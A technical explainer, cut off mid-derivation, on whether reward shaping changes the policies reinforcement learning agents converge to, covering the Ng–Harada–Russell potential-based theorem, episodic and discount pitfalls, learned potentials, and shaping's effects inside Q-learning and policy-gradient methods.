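# Whether reward shaping changes the policies that reinforcement learning agents converge to

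## Shaped rewards, sparse rewards and what counts as the same policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers could reward only success, but an agent that rarely succeeds would then have almost nothing to learn from. They therefore often add other terms, such as a small reward for getting closer to the goal or a small penalty for jerky movement. This practice is called reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes it as supplementing the task reward with an auxiliary signal while, in the classical setting, keeping the original objective as the standard of evaluation. Whether an agent trained with the extra terms ends up doing the same thing as an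 agent trained without them depends heavily on what "the same thing" means.

### The learning problem

Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and produces a reward r. For a robot arm the state might consist of the joint angles and the position of a target, and the action of a command to each joint. A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and it may be deterministic or partly random. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

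r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.97, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.54 if it arrives in 20 steps and about 0.22 if it arrives in 50.

Most algorithms also estimate a value function. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy does on average.

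An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be several. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an online introduction to the field, notes that when two or more actions in a state tie for the highest Q, all of them are optimal and an optimal policy may pick among them at random. So even a perfect learner may produce different policies when trained twice on the same reward.

### Three rewards for one robot arm

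Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated arms to bring their tip to a target and keep it there, in episodes of 125 steps that end early if the arm collides. They tried three rewards:

- The sparse reward is 1 when the tip is at the target without a collision, and 0 otherwise.
- The "semi-sparse" reward keeps a bonus for reaching the target and adds a term that rises in a straight line as the distance shrinks. It is a shaped reward in the ordinary sense, a task reward with something added.
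- The dense reward drops the bonus and pays exp(−20d), where d is the distance to the target in metres. That comes to almost nothing at half a metre, 0.14 at ten centimetres and 0.82 at one centimetre.

With a 1 cm target, learning from the sparse reward failed completely. An arm moving at random has a 0.006% chance of hitting a target that small, so it needs about 2 million steps on average to receive its first reward. Learning succeeded with both of the other rewards.

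The form of the added term also matters. *Semi-sparse* gives reward at every step for being near the target, so an arm that hovers nearby keeps earning. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) instead rewards progress, in a task where a gripper digs objects out of granular material. The gripper gets 800 for retrieving the object, plus 20 × (1/(dₜ + 0.1) − 1/(dₜ₋₁ + 0.1)) at each step. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last distances, so the step rewards can't total more than 200 and moving back and forth earns nothing. Apart from the discount, the step reward has the potential-based form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

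### The algorithms

A reward does nothing until some algorithm learns from it, and a handful of algorithms recur throughout the literature on shaping.

Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the optimal policy. After each step it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It usually explores by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. The maximum of noisy estimates tends to be too high, and double DQN (DDQN) reduces this error by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another.

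Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, where advantage is measured against a learned V(s). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does the same, but removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a small fraction in one update. Both are on-policy, meaning they learn from data collected with the current policy, and both explore by sampling actions from it. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the updates favour rewards the agent has already found, so the policy typically becomes less random during training and can get trapped in a local optimum.

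Two further methods are off-policy, meaning they store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. Both train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate, again to guard against overestimation. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) learns a deterministic policy, so OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG* adds random noise to its actions during training to make it explore. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a stochastic policy and maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* recommends taking the mean action at test time instead of sampling one, which tends to improve performance. A SAC run therefore yields one policy for exploring and another for evaluation, so anyone comparing "final policies" has to specify which they mean.

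### Optimal policies, converged policies and plateaus

The reward and the environment alone determine which policies are optimal. The converged policy is whatever a particular training run settles on, and it may not be optimal. For example, when Weihing and Eivazi added a large penalty for acceleration, their robot arm learned to collide at once, which ended the episode and stopped the penalties. If the arm had held still, it would have incurred almost no penalty and kept receiving some reward for its distance to the target, so the policy that training found was probably not optimal under that reward.

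It is also hard to tell whether a run has converged. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, studied PPO on a locomotion task with 512 different simulated robot bodies. Some runs levelled off well below what PPO could reach. Their policies were still changing a lot with each update, but they were moving erratically around a local optimum because the updates were too large for the noise in the data. When the researchers constrained a stalled agent to stay closer to its earlier policies, it resumed learning immediately and reached the higher level. Too strong a constraint slowed learning so much that the run did not converge within its training budget. In Kinetix, a harder physics environment, standard configurations levelled off before ten billion steps, while a version with over a million parallel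 environments kept improving up to a trillion.

More training can also lower a policy's score. *DynamAuction* (2026) trained PPO to bid in repeated auctions and then extended training of the chosen configuration to ten times its original length. One run scored 3.59 after 5 million steps, 3.31 after 10 million and 2.61 after 50 million, so the final policy's score depends on when training stops.

Researchers need a rule for deciding when training has converged. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a smooth curve to validation accuracy and takes the earliest point after which the curve stays nearly flat for the next tenth of the plotted run and gains little more before the run ends. This is a sensible working rule, but it only measures gains within the plotted run, so a plateau of the kind Beukman and colleagues describe would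 count as convergence.

### What "the same final policy" can mean

There are at least three things a researcher might have in mind.

1. **The same optimal set.** Two rewards agree in this sense if exactly the same policies are optimal under both. One can settle the matter by proof, without training anything.
2. **The same score.** Two trained policies agree in this sense if they do equally well on the task metric, the measure of success the designer cares about, whatever reward each one learned from.
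3. **The same behaviour.** Here the policies have to take the same actions, visit the same states, walk with the same gait or follow the same route.

A small example shows the difference between having the same optimal policies, the same score and the same behaviour. Suppose a robot has to get around a pillar to reach a door, and going left or right takes six steps. The reward is 1 on arrival and γ is 0.99, so either route has a return of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Both routes are optimal, and so is tossing a coin to choose between them. Two training runs with this reward might well produce one robot that goes left and another that goes right, with the same optimal set and the same score but different behaviour. If we subtract 0.01 for every step on the right-hand side, the optimal set changes because going left becomes the only optimal route. Yet a robot that learns this new reward perfectly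 arrives no sooner and no more often than before, and if it already went left, its behaviour doesn't change either.

Something similar happens in less artificial settings. Weihing and Eivazi compared two ways of controlling their arm, one in which the policy outputs joint angles and one in which it outputs changes to the current angles. Both used the dense reward, and their success rates were 96.5% and 96.4%, where success meant touching the target at least once without a collision. But the first policy jittered in and out of the target about 22 times per episode and spent 42 of the 125 steps inside it, while the second almost never left and spent 99 steps there. The control scheme caused this difference, not shaping, but anyone who looked only at the success rate would have called the two policies equivalent.

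For behaviour one needs a measure. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take two policies from separate runs, compare the probabilities they give to each action in a state, and average the difference over states that the trained policies actually visit:

E over pairs of runs [ E over visited states s [ D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s)) ] ]

D is any non-negative measure of distance between probability distributions, and a total near zero means that the runs behave alike. Restricting the measure to visited states is reasonable because disagreement about a state that no policy enters doesn't affect what happens. However, the restriction also means that policies the measure treats as the same may behave differently in another environment. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*,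 found, for example, policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but rely on different features internally. Ensembles of these policies coped better with shifted conditions than single policies did.

### How much two runs differ anyway

Many parts of training are random, including the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions, the starting states and the order in which the algorithm processes its data. A random seed fixes these draws. Small early differences can grow because the agent generates its own training data. For example, a robot that first finds the left-hand route by chance collects more experience of the left-hand side and gets better at navigating it.

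The resulting differences are large. Hussing and colleagues trained two strong algorithms with ten seeds each on 18 simulated control tasks. Returns were consistently high, but the policies from different seeds were very far apart. In videos of three runs of a simulated cheetah, one began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. The researchers then changed the algorithm so that its policy stays more random wherever its two value estimates disagree. This reduced the distance between runs by about two orders of magnitude with little loss of return, so the tasks did not require the variety.

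The random seed sometimes determines whether a policy is useful. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with some seeds, a simulated robot learned to turn a peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on real hardware.

Scores have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average learning curves differed with a p-value of 0.0016. If one group had used a shaped reward, it would have been natural to conclude that shaping works. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows the problem in an actual comparison of two reward objectives, with three seeds each, that measured how far behaviour depended on a particular input. The averages for the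 two objectives were about 0.06 apart, but the three runs of one objective ranged from −0.07 to +0.11.

To show that shaping changed the final policy, an experiment must compare the differences between conditions with the differences among runs within each condition. Suppose we train ten runs with a sparse reward and ten with a shaped one, then measure the distance between every pair of policies on a common set of states. If a sparse run and a shaped run are on average no further apart than two sparse runs or two shaped runs, the experiment has found no effect of the reward on behaviour, even if videos of two particular runs look very different.

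### Speed, score and behaviour

"Shaping helps" can mean that the agent learns faster, that it reaches a better final score, or that it ends with different behavior. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn to rotate a crystal into a target orientation. The sparse version gives a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the target. The dense version also rewards the direction and size of each move. Over five seeds, the sparse agents learned more slowly but reached the same performance as the dense agents by the end of training. If training had stopped halfway, the scores would have differed. The learning curves don't show whether the two groups rotate the crystal in the same way.

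A fixed training budget makes it especially easy to confuse learning speed with final score. *Support2Sim* (2026) compares dense and sparse rewards for a robot arm with all other PPO settings held equal, gives each run about 3 million steps, and evaluates the checkpoint with the highest success rate. This fairly tests which reward gets further in 3 million steps. It does not show whether a sparse run that lags has settled on a worse policy or just needs more training, and the best checkpoint may not be the policy the run would have settled on.

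Faster learning also does not always lead to a better policy. In Weihing and Eivazi's experiments with a robot arm and no obstacle, the agent trained with the dense reward learned faster and was more precise than the one trained with the semi-sparse reward. When they put an obstacle in the arm's way, the semi-sparse agent learned slightly more slowly but converged to a safer policy, with 1.5% fewer self-collisions and 1% fewer collisions with the obstacle. If those figures are percentage points, they are at least three times the spread the paper reports for similar runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

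## Proofs about which shaped rewards keep the optimal policy

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that one form of reward shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged and that no other form is guaranteed to do so. Most later work on reward shaping builds on this proof.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are learning problems where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following term to the reward for every step from s to s′:

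F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a potential-based shaping term does not change the set of optimal policies. A designer would normally give higher potentials to states nearer the goal, so that the agent gains reward for moving toward it and loses reward for moving away. But the optimal policies stay the same even if the designer chooses the potentials badly.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards along a run of T steps, with the same discounting as the return:

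[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives in a state and with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. Only the ends of the sum survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route.

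The argument also applies to policies that are not optimal. A policy whose return was 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below the best after shaping, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Shaping also preserves the ranking among the policies that a limited agent can follow. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) rely on this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* for an agent that sees only a few grid squares around itself, although the original theorem is about policies with access to the full state.

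The same result holds for Q-values. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from Q(s, a) for every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. If the designer set Φ(s) to the optimal value of each state, the shaped optimal values would all be zero, and the agent could act optimally by considering only its next reward. However, the designer would need to know the optimal values beforehand, which would make training unnecessary.

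### An example with three states

Suppose an agent starts in state A. From A it can walk to B, and from B it can go back to A or on to the goal, where the episode ends. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, γ is 0.9, and the potentials of A, B and the goal are −2, −1 and 0.

The step from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The step from B to the goal earns 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1, plus the task reward of 1. Walking from A to the goal therefore returns 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9, compared with 0.9 without shaping.

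If the agent moves between A and B forever, each step forward earns 1.1 and each step back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. The discounted total is (1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.9²) = 2.0, compared with 0 without shaping. Shaping raises both returns by 2, which is −Φ(A), so walking to the goal is still better by 0.9.

A designer unfamiliar with potentials might instead give a bonus of 1 for each step closer to the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking to the goal then gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, but following the loop gives a bonus of 1 on every second step, for a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26.

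| Reward | Walk to the goal | Loop forever | Advantage of walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Potential-based shaping | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Bonus of 1 per step closer | 2.8 | 5.26 | −2.46 |

With the naive bonus, an agent that learns the optimal policy will never reach the goal. Any bonus above about 0.27, even one smaller than the goal reward, makes the loop optimal.

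*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

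Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the return from such a loop. Suppose the bonus equals the increase in Φ when a step raises it, and zero otherwise. The rises and falls around a closed loop are equal, so the agent collects half of the total absolute change in Φ on every round. In their grid task, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever gives a return of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. None of their 20 runs with this kind of bonus learned the task.

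### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the dynamics or the task reward, a potential-based term is the only addition to the reward that is certain to be safe. For any other term, there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also safe, but that is not an added term.)

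Roughly, the reason is that a shaping term without the potential-based form must give different total rewards along two infinite paths from the same starting state. One could then build an environment where the agent chooses between those paths and the task reward slightly favours the one with the lower shaping total. The shaping would outweigh the task reward, and the agent would choose the wrong path.

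Designers usually know something about the dynamics, for example that a robot can't pass through a wall. Jenner and colleagues showed that this kind of knowledge rarely makes other forms of shaping safe. If the designer knows only that certain transitions are impossible, potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, one action might lead to the first and another to the second. This condition is enough because the proof of the converse requires only that the agent might be able to control which successor it reaches.

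Some other bonuses also keep the optimal policy in particular tasks. In the three-state example, a bonus of 0.1 for each step closer does so, because walking to the goal returns 1.09 and the loop returns only 0.53. But we can tell this only because we know the layout, the discount and the size of the goal reward, and a designer who knows all that has mostly solved the task already.

### Conditions that are easy to break

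The cancellation leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes in the proof because the episode runs forever. In real training, an episode usually stops at a goal or a crash, so the term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the policy influences both.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes this, because the agent then loses on the last step whatever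 it gained by reaching a high potential. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work, because the same difference in potentials could occur one step before the end.

This rule can produce strange rewards on single steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use negative potentials that rise to 0 at the goal, in a grid where stepping into lava also ends the episode, so the lava has potential 0 too. With straight-line distance as the potential, a step into lava halfway along the route earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Stepping into lava is still never optimal, because the discounted shaping total is the same whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, and only the goal gives the task reward. An agent that has only learned to look a few steps ahead could easily prefer the lava.

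The rule that the final state must have zero potential is easy to overlook, even when testing the theorem. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's judgement of progress as the potential and argue that these judgements can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies. They checked this on a task with three states and γ = 0.9, where the best policy finishes in two steps and returns 0.9. It remained optimal under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. However, with a potential of 1 everywhere, the shaped return was 0.71, which is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, so the final state must have kept its potential of 1. If the potential were instead −3 in the final state and 0 elsewhere, finishing would return about −1.5, which is worse than the −1 an agent gets by standing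 still forever.

Time limits raise the same problem. Grześ treats the state where a time limit cuts off an episode as a final state, so he sets its potential to zero for that episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential as it is and accept a small error. With their limit of T = 324 steps and γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.04, so shaping can change the difference in return between two policies by at most 0.08 times the largest potential. Accepting this error is reasonable for long episodes, but at 50 steps γᵀ would be about 0.6, and without discounting it stays at 1 however long the episode is.

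Devlin and Kudenko (2012) state in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the shaping term must also use the same discount as the agent. If the shaping term in the three-state example uses 0.8 while the agent uses 0.9, the step from A to B gives a reward of 1.2, the step back gives −0.6, and the final step gives 2 as before. Walking to the goal then has a return of 3.0 and the loop has a return of about 3.47, so the loop is optimal, even though the same potentials preserved the optimal policy when the discounts matched. In general, if the shaping term uses γ′ and the agent uses γ, every step gains an extra ordinary reward of (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′). Here γ′ is too small and the potentials are negative, so the extra reward encourages the agent to stay away from the goal.

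The gripper that digs for objects in granular material receives the undiscounted difference between two potentials, so γ′ = 1. If its learner used γ = 0.99, the mismatch would add a reward of up to 2 per step for staying close to the object. That is small compared with the reward of 800 for retrieving the object, but it might not be if the retrieval reward were smaller.

The theorem's guarantee covers the discounted return but not the plain sum of shaped rewards, so judging training by the plain sum can favor an agent that never reaches the goal. In the three-state example, each round trip between A and B adds 0.3 to the plain sum. After 22 steps, an agent that keeps looping has collected 3.3, more than the 3.1 for walking to the goal.

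### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed. Many designers would like to update it as they or the agent learn more about the task, and some researchers believed that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. If t is the time when the agent arrives in s, and t′ the time when it arrives in s′, the shaping term becomes

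F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The potential added when the agent arrives in a state is the same number subtracted when it leaves, even if Φ has changed in the meantime, so the sum cancels as before. An implementation must therefore store the old value instead of recalculating it. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with random potentials that never settled, and the guarantee held.

The cancellation breaks easily, as it does with the progress scores of Hounwanou and colleagues. Their language model scores each state relative to the current subgoal g, and the shaping term is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). When the agent completes a subgoal on arriving in s′, that step adds the score of s′ for the old subgoal, but the next step subtracts its score for the new one, Φ(s′, g′). The two don't cancel, so the proof only covers stretches in which the subgoal stays the same. Scoring s′ against the new subgoal in both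 steps would fix this.

### Turning advice into a potential

People often have advice about actions, such as "go right or down", that can be hard to express as a potential. If an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, the difference between the potentials is zero, ignoring discounting, so the agent gets no extra reward for following the advice.

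*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed learning the potential instead. The expert supplies any reward function, R†. While the agent learns its usual Q-values, it also learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), using −R† as the reward. Once Φ is accurate, it equals −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R† on average. The agent would thus receive the expert's reward, apparently with the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

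They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid, with an expert who rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over time, because it found a loop much like the one in the bicycle example. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than an agent without advice.

The converse gives a reason to be suspicious of methods said to preserve the optimal policy for every possible R†. If the shaping term equals R† on average, the agent is in effect training on the task reward plus R†, and some choices of R† change which policy is optimal.

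A potential that depends on the action shifts the Q-values of different actions in the same state by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before it picks the best action. Harutyunyan and colleagues mistakenly argued that the shift equals the initial potential, so that starting Φ at zero makes this step unnecessary. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the shift at time t is the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), which is generally not zero. Harutyunyan co-wrote the 2020 paper.

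Behboudian (2020), in a master's thesis of the same title, demonstrated the problem on a 2 × 2 grid with an expert who rewards moves away from the goal. The original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with much more exploration. Adding Φₜ back fixed that, but when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative for the recommended actions. The agent adds back the latest value, which is lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction discourages those actions.

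Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and learns separate values Φ from the expert's reward. It then chooses actions by Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a), where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by an equal amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent chooses actions by its Q-values alone, though it keeps what it learned while following the advice. In the 2 × 2 grid this worked with both good and bad advice, but it worked best when bad advice was faded out over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, so the designer has to guess how good the advice is. Fading also helps only if enough training remains for the agent to unlearn what it learned from bad advice.

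### Shaping without a potential

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, wanted to keep exploration bonuses for as long as they are useful to the agent. These bonuses typically reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The researchers reason that keeping the optimal policies only requires every action that is optimal for the task to remain optimal and every other action to remain worse, which is less than the potential-based form guarantees. The total bonus that follows an action may therefore depend on the action, as long as it doesn't change which actions are optimal.

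ADOPS compares the value of each action with and without the bonus. If the bonus would make a suboptimal action at least as good as an optimal one, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the suboptimal action is slightly worse. If the bonus would make an optimal action worse than a suboptimal one, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

The formula changes only one part of the naive bonus in the three-state example: the step from B back to A now carries a penalty of slightly more than 0.52. This lowers the loop's return from 5.26 to just under 2.8, the return for walking to the goal. Walking to the goal is therefore optimal again under the shaped reward, but only by a tiny margin, whereas potential-based shaping would have kept the loop's return 0.9 lower than that of walking to the goal. With so small a margin, an agent that learns imperfectly might well end up looping and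 never reach the goal.

The ideal version of ADOPS also needs the true optimal values, which no agent has at the start of training. In practice it uses the agent's own estimates. While those estimates are wrong, the method may apply its corrections to the wrong actions.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't establish which of a task's optimal policies an agent will learn. For example, if a robot can pass a pillar equally well on the left or the right, a potential that is higher on the left leaves both routes optimal. But while exploring, the robot will probably discover the left route first and may never try the right.

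With several agents, potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Devlin and Kudenko note that it can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. In a coordination game that Grześ discusses, one equilibrium gives a reward of 10 and another gives 9, so a group could score lower with shaping than without it, even though every condition of the theorem holds.

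Policy invariance alone does not guarantee that an agent reaches an optimal policy. In Q-learning with a table of values, the estimates converge to the optimal values if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate decreases at a suitable rate. Together with policy invariance, this means that shaped and sparse training both end in policies that are optimal for the task. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for tables, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing different initial Q-values.

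A deep network that trains for a fixed number of steps has no such guarantee. Hounwanou and colleagues therefore separate the optimum of the shaped task from the agent's progress towards it, and their proof addresses only the optimum. Forbes and colleagues found that preserving the optimum did not ensure better progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are extremely rare. They tested PIES and two methods that convert an exploration bonus into a potential-based form. All three preserve the optimal policies in theory, but none outperformed an agent that received the unconverted bonus, which is not guaranteed to preserve them.

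## Analyses of what shaping does inside different learning algorithms

The same potential-based reward can have very different effects in different algorithms. Q-learning uses rewards to update a table of values, PPO compares them with the predictions of a critic network that estimates the value function V, and SAC weighs them against a bonus for randomness. Tracing a shaping term through these calculations shows where it enters and when its effect fades.

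### Q-learning: shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora's proof compares two learners. The first starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping term F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second receives only the task reward, but starts every entry Q(s, a) at Φ(s). Both go through the same experiences, and after each step Q-learning changes one entry by a learning rate times the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

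where the first learner's r includes F. Suppose that, so far, the second table equals the first plus Φ(s). Then the second learner's error contains an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly the F that the first learner receives. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the second still equals the first plus Φ(s).

In the earlier three-state example, A, B and the goal have potentials of −2, −1 and 0, and γ = 0.9. On the first walk from A to B, the shaped learner's error is its shaping reward, 1.1. The other learner receives no reward, but its error is also 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1.

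The two learners also choose the same actions, because Φ(s) shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect rules that depend only on the differences between Q-values, as nearly all the usual rules do, including taking the best action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Given the same random draws, the learners choose the same actions throughout training and finish with the same policy, whether or not it is optimal.

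In a tabular learner, a fixed potential is an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes from this equivalence that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, but that is true only relative to an unshaped learner whose values start at Φ. Shaping can make a large difference relative to a learner whose values start at zero. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal, values that start too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, values that start too high keep that growth polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so the agent moves on to others.

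*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial values don't suit it. The potential was set to the optimal values on a 25 × 25 grid, so the best action in each state had a shaped value of 0 and all others were negative. An agent whose value table started at 1 had to try every action, perhaps several times, before it could identify the best one. With a table that started at −1, whatever action the agent tried first could look better than the untried ones. Neither agent converged in 100,000 steps, while one that started at 0 learned quickly.

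### The per-step term and constant shifts

Adding and subtracting Φ(s′) splits the shaping reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part of the shaping reward rewards progress. The agent receives the second part even when it stays in the same state, and the sign of this part is opposite to the potential's. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with potential −1 earns 0.01 per step. Over the 324-step episodes that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, the undiscounted total is 3.24. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is only 1, which equals −Φ(s₀), the amount every policy receives from shaping under the invariance theorem.

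Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-final state changes the reward on the last step by −c and on every earlier step by −c(1 − γ). The discounted total changes by −c no matter when the episode ends, so the optimal policies stay the same. But a learner that has seen only a few steps has received quite different rewards.

Müller and Kudenko use such a shift to match the potential to the initial Q-values. If every entry starts at Q₀, the first update to an action raises its value only if

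R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

where R′ is the shaped reward. Suppose that Q₀ is 0 and each step costs 1. Small shaping rewards can't make R′ positive, so even a step towards the goal looks worse than an action the agent hasn't tried. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential adds b to every ordinary step, so b = 1 cancels the cost, and only the shaping term then determines whether an action looks good or bad.

The drawback is that the shift rewards ending an episode in any state. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, it lowers every non-final potential by 20, so the last step earns an extra 20. In the researchers' grid experiments with a cost per step, this shift worked best, but some runs never converged. The researchers stopped episodes after 250 steps and treated the state where each one stopped as final, so some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

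The shift also helped DQN, where a designer can't easily set the initial values. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of -1 per step. Agents solved this task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, performance stayed close to zero when b was above 0. These runs had fixed budgets, so they don't show whether the failed agents would eventually have recovered.

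Adding a constant to the potential cannot make the sign of the shaping reward match the direction of progress at every step. When the potential is positive, progress smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential receives a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, any improvement below about 0.1 is penalized. When the potential is negative, a small enough step backwards receives a positive reward.

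### Policy gradients and the critic

Policy-gradient methods learn from advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s). Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so

A′(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s, a)

This holds for every policy, including bad ones. An algorithm that used exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without shaping, and reach the same final policy. Shaping would not speed up learning or keep the algorithm from getting stuck in a local optimum.

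In practice, algorithms estimate advantages from samples. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies each update by the return that followed the action. If the final potential is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(sₜ) from that return. Because the same amount is subtracted for every action in that state, the average update doesn't change, but individual updates can become more or less noisy.

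PPO usually relies on the critic's temporal-difference error, which measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Khabibullaev and Dandekar show what happens when the critic has learned the shaped values, V − Φ:

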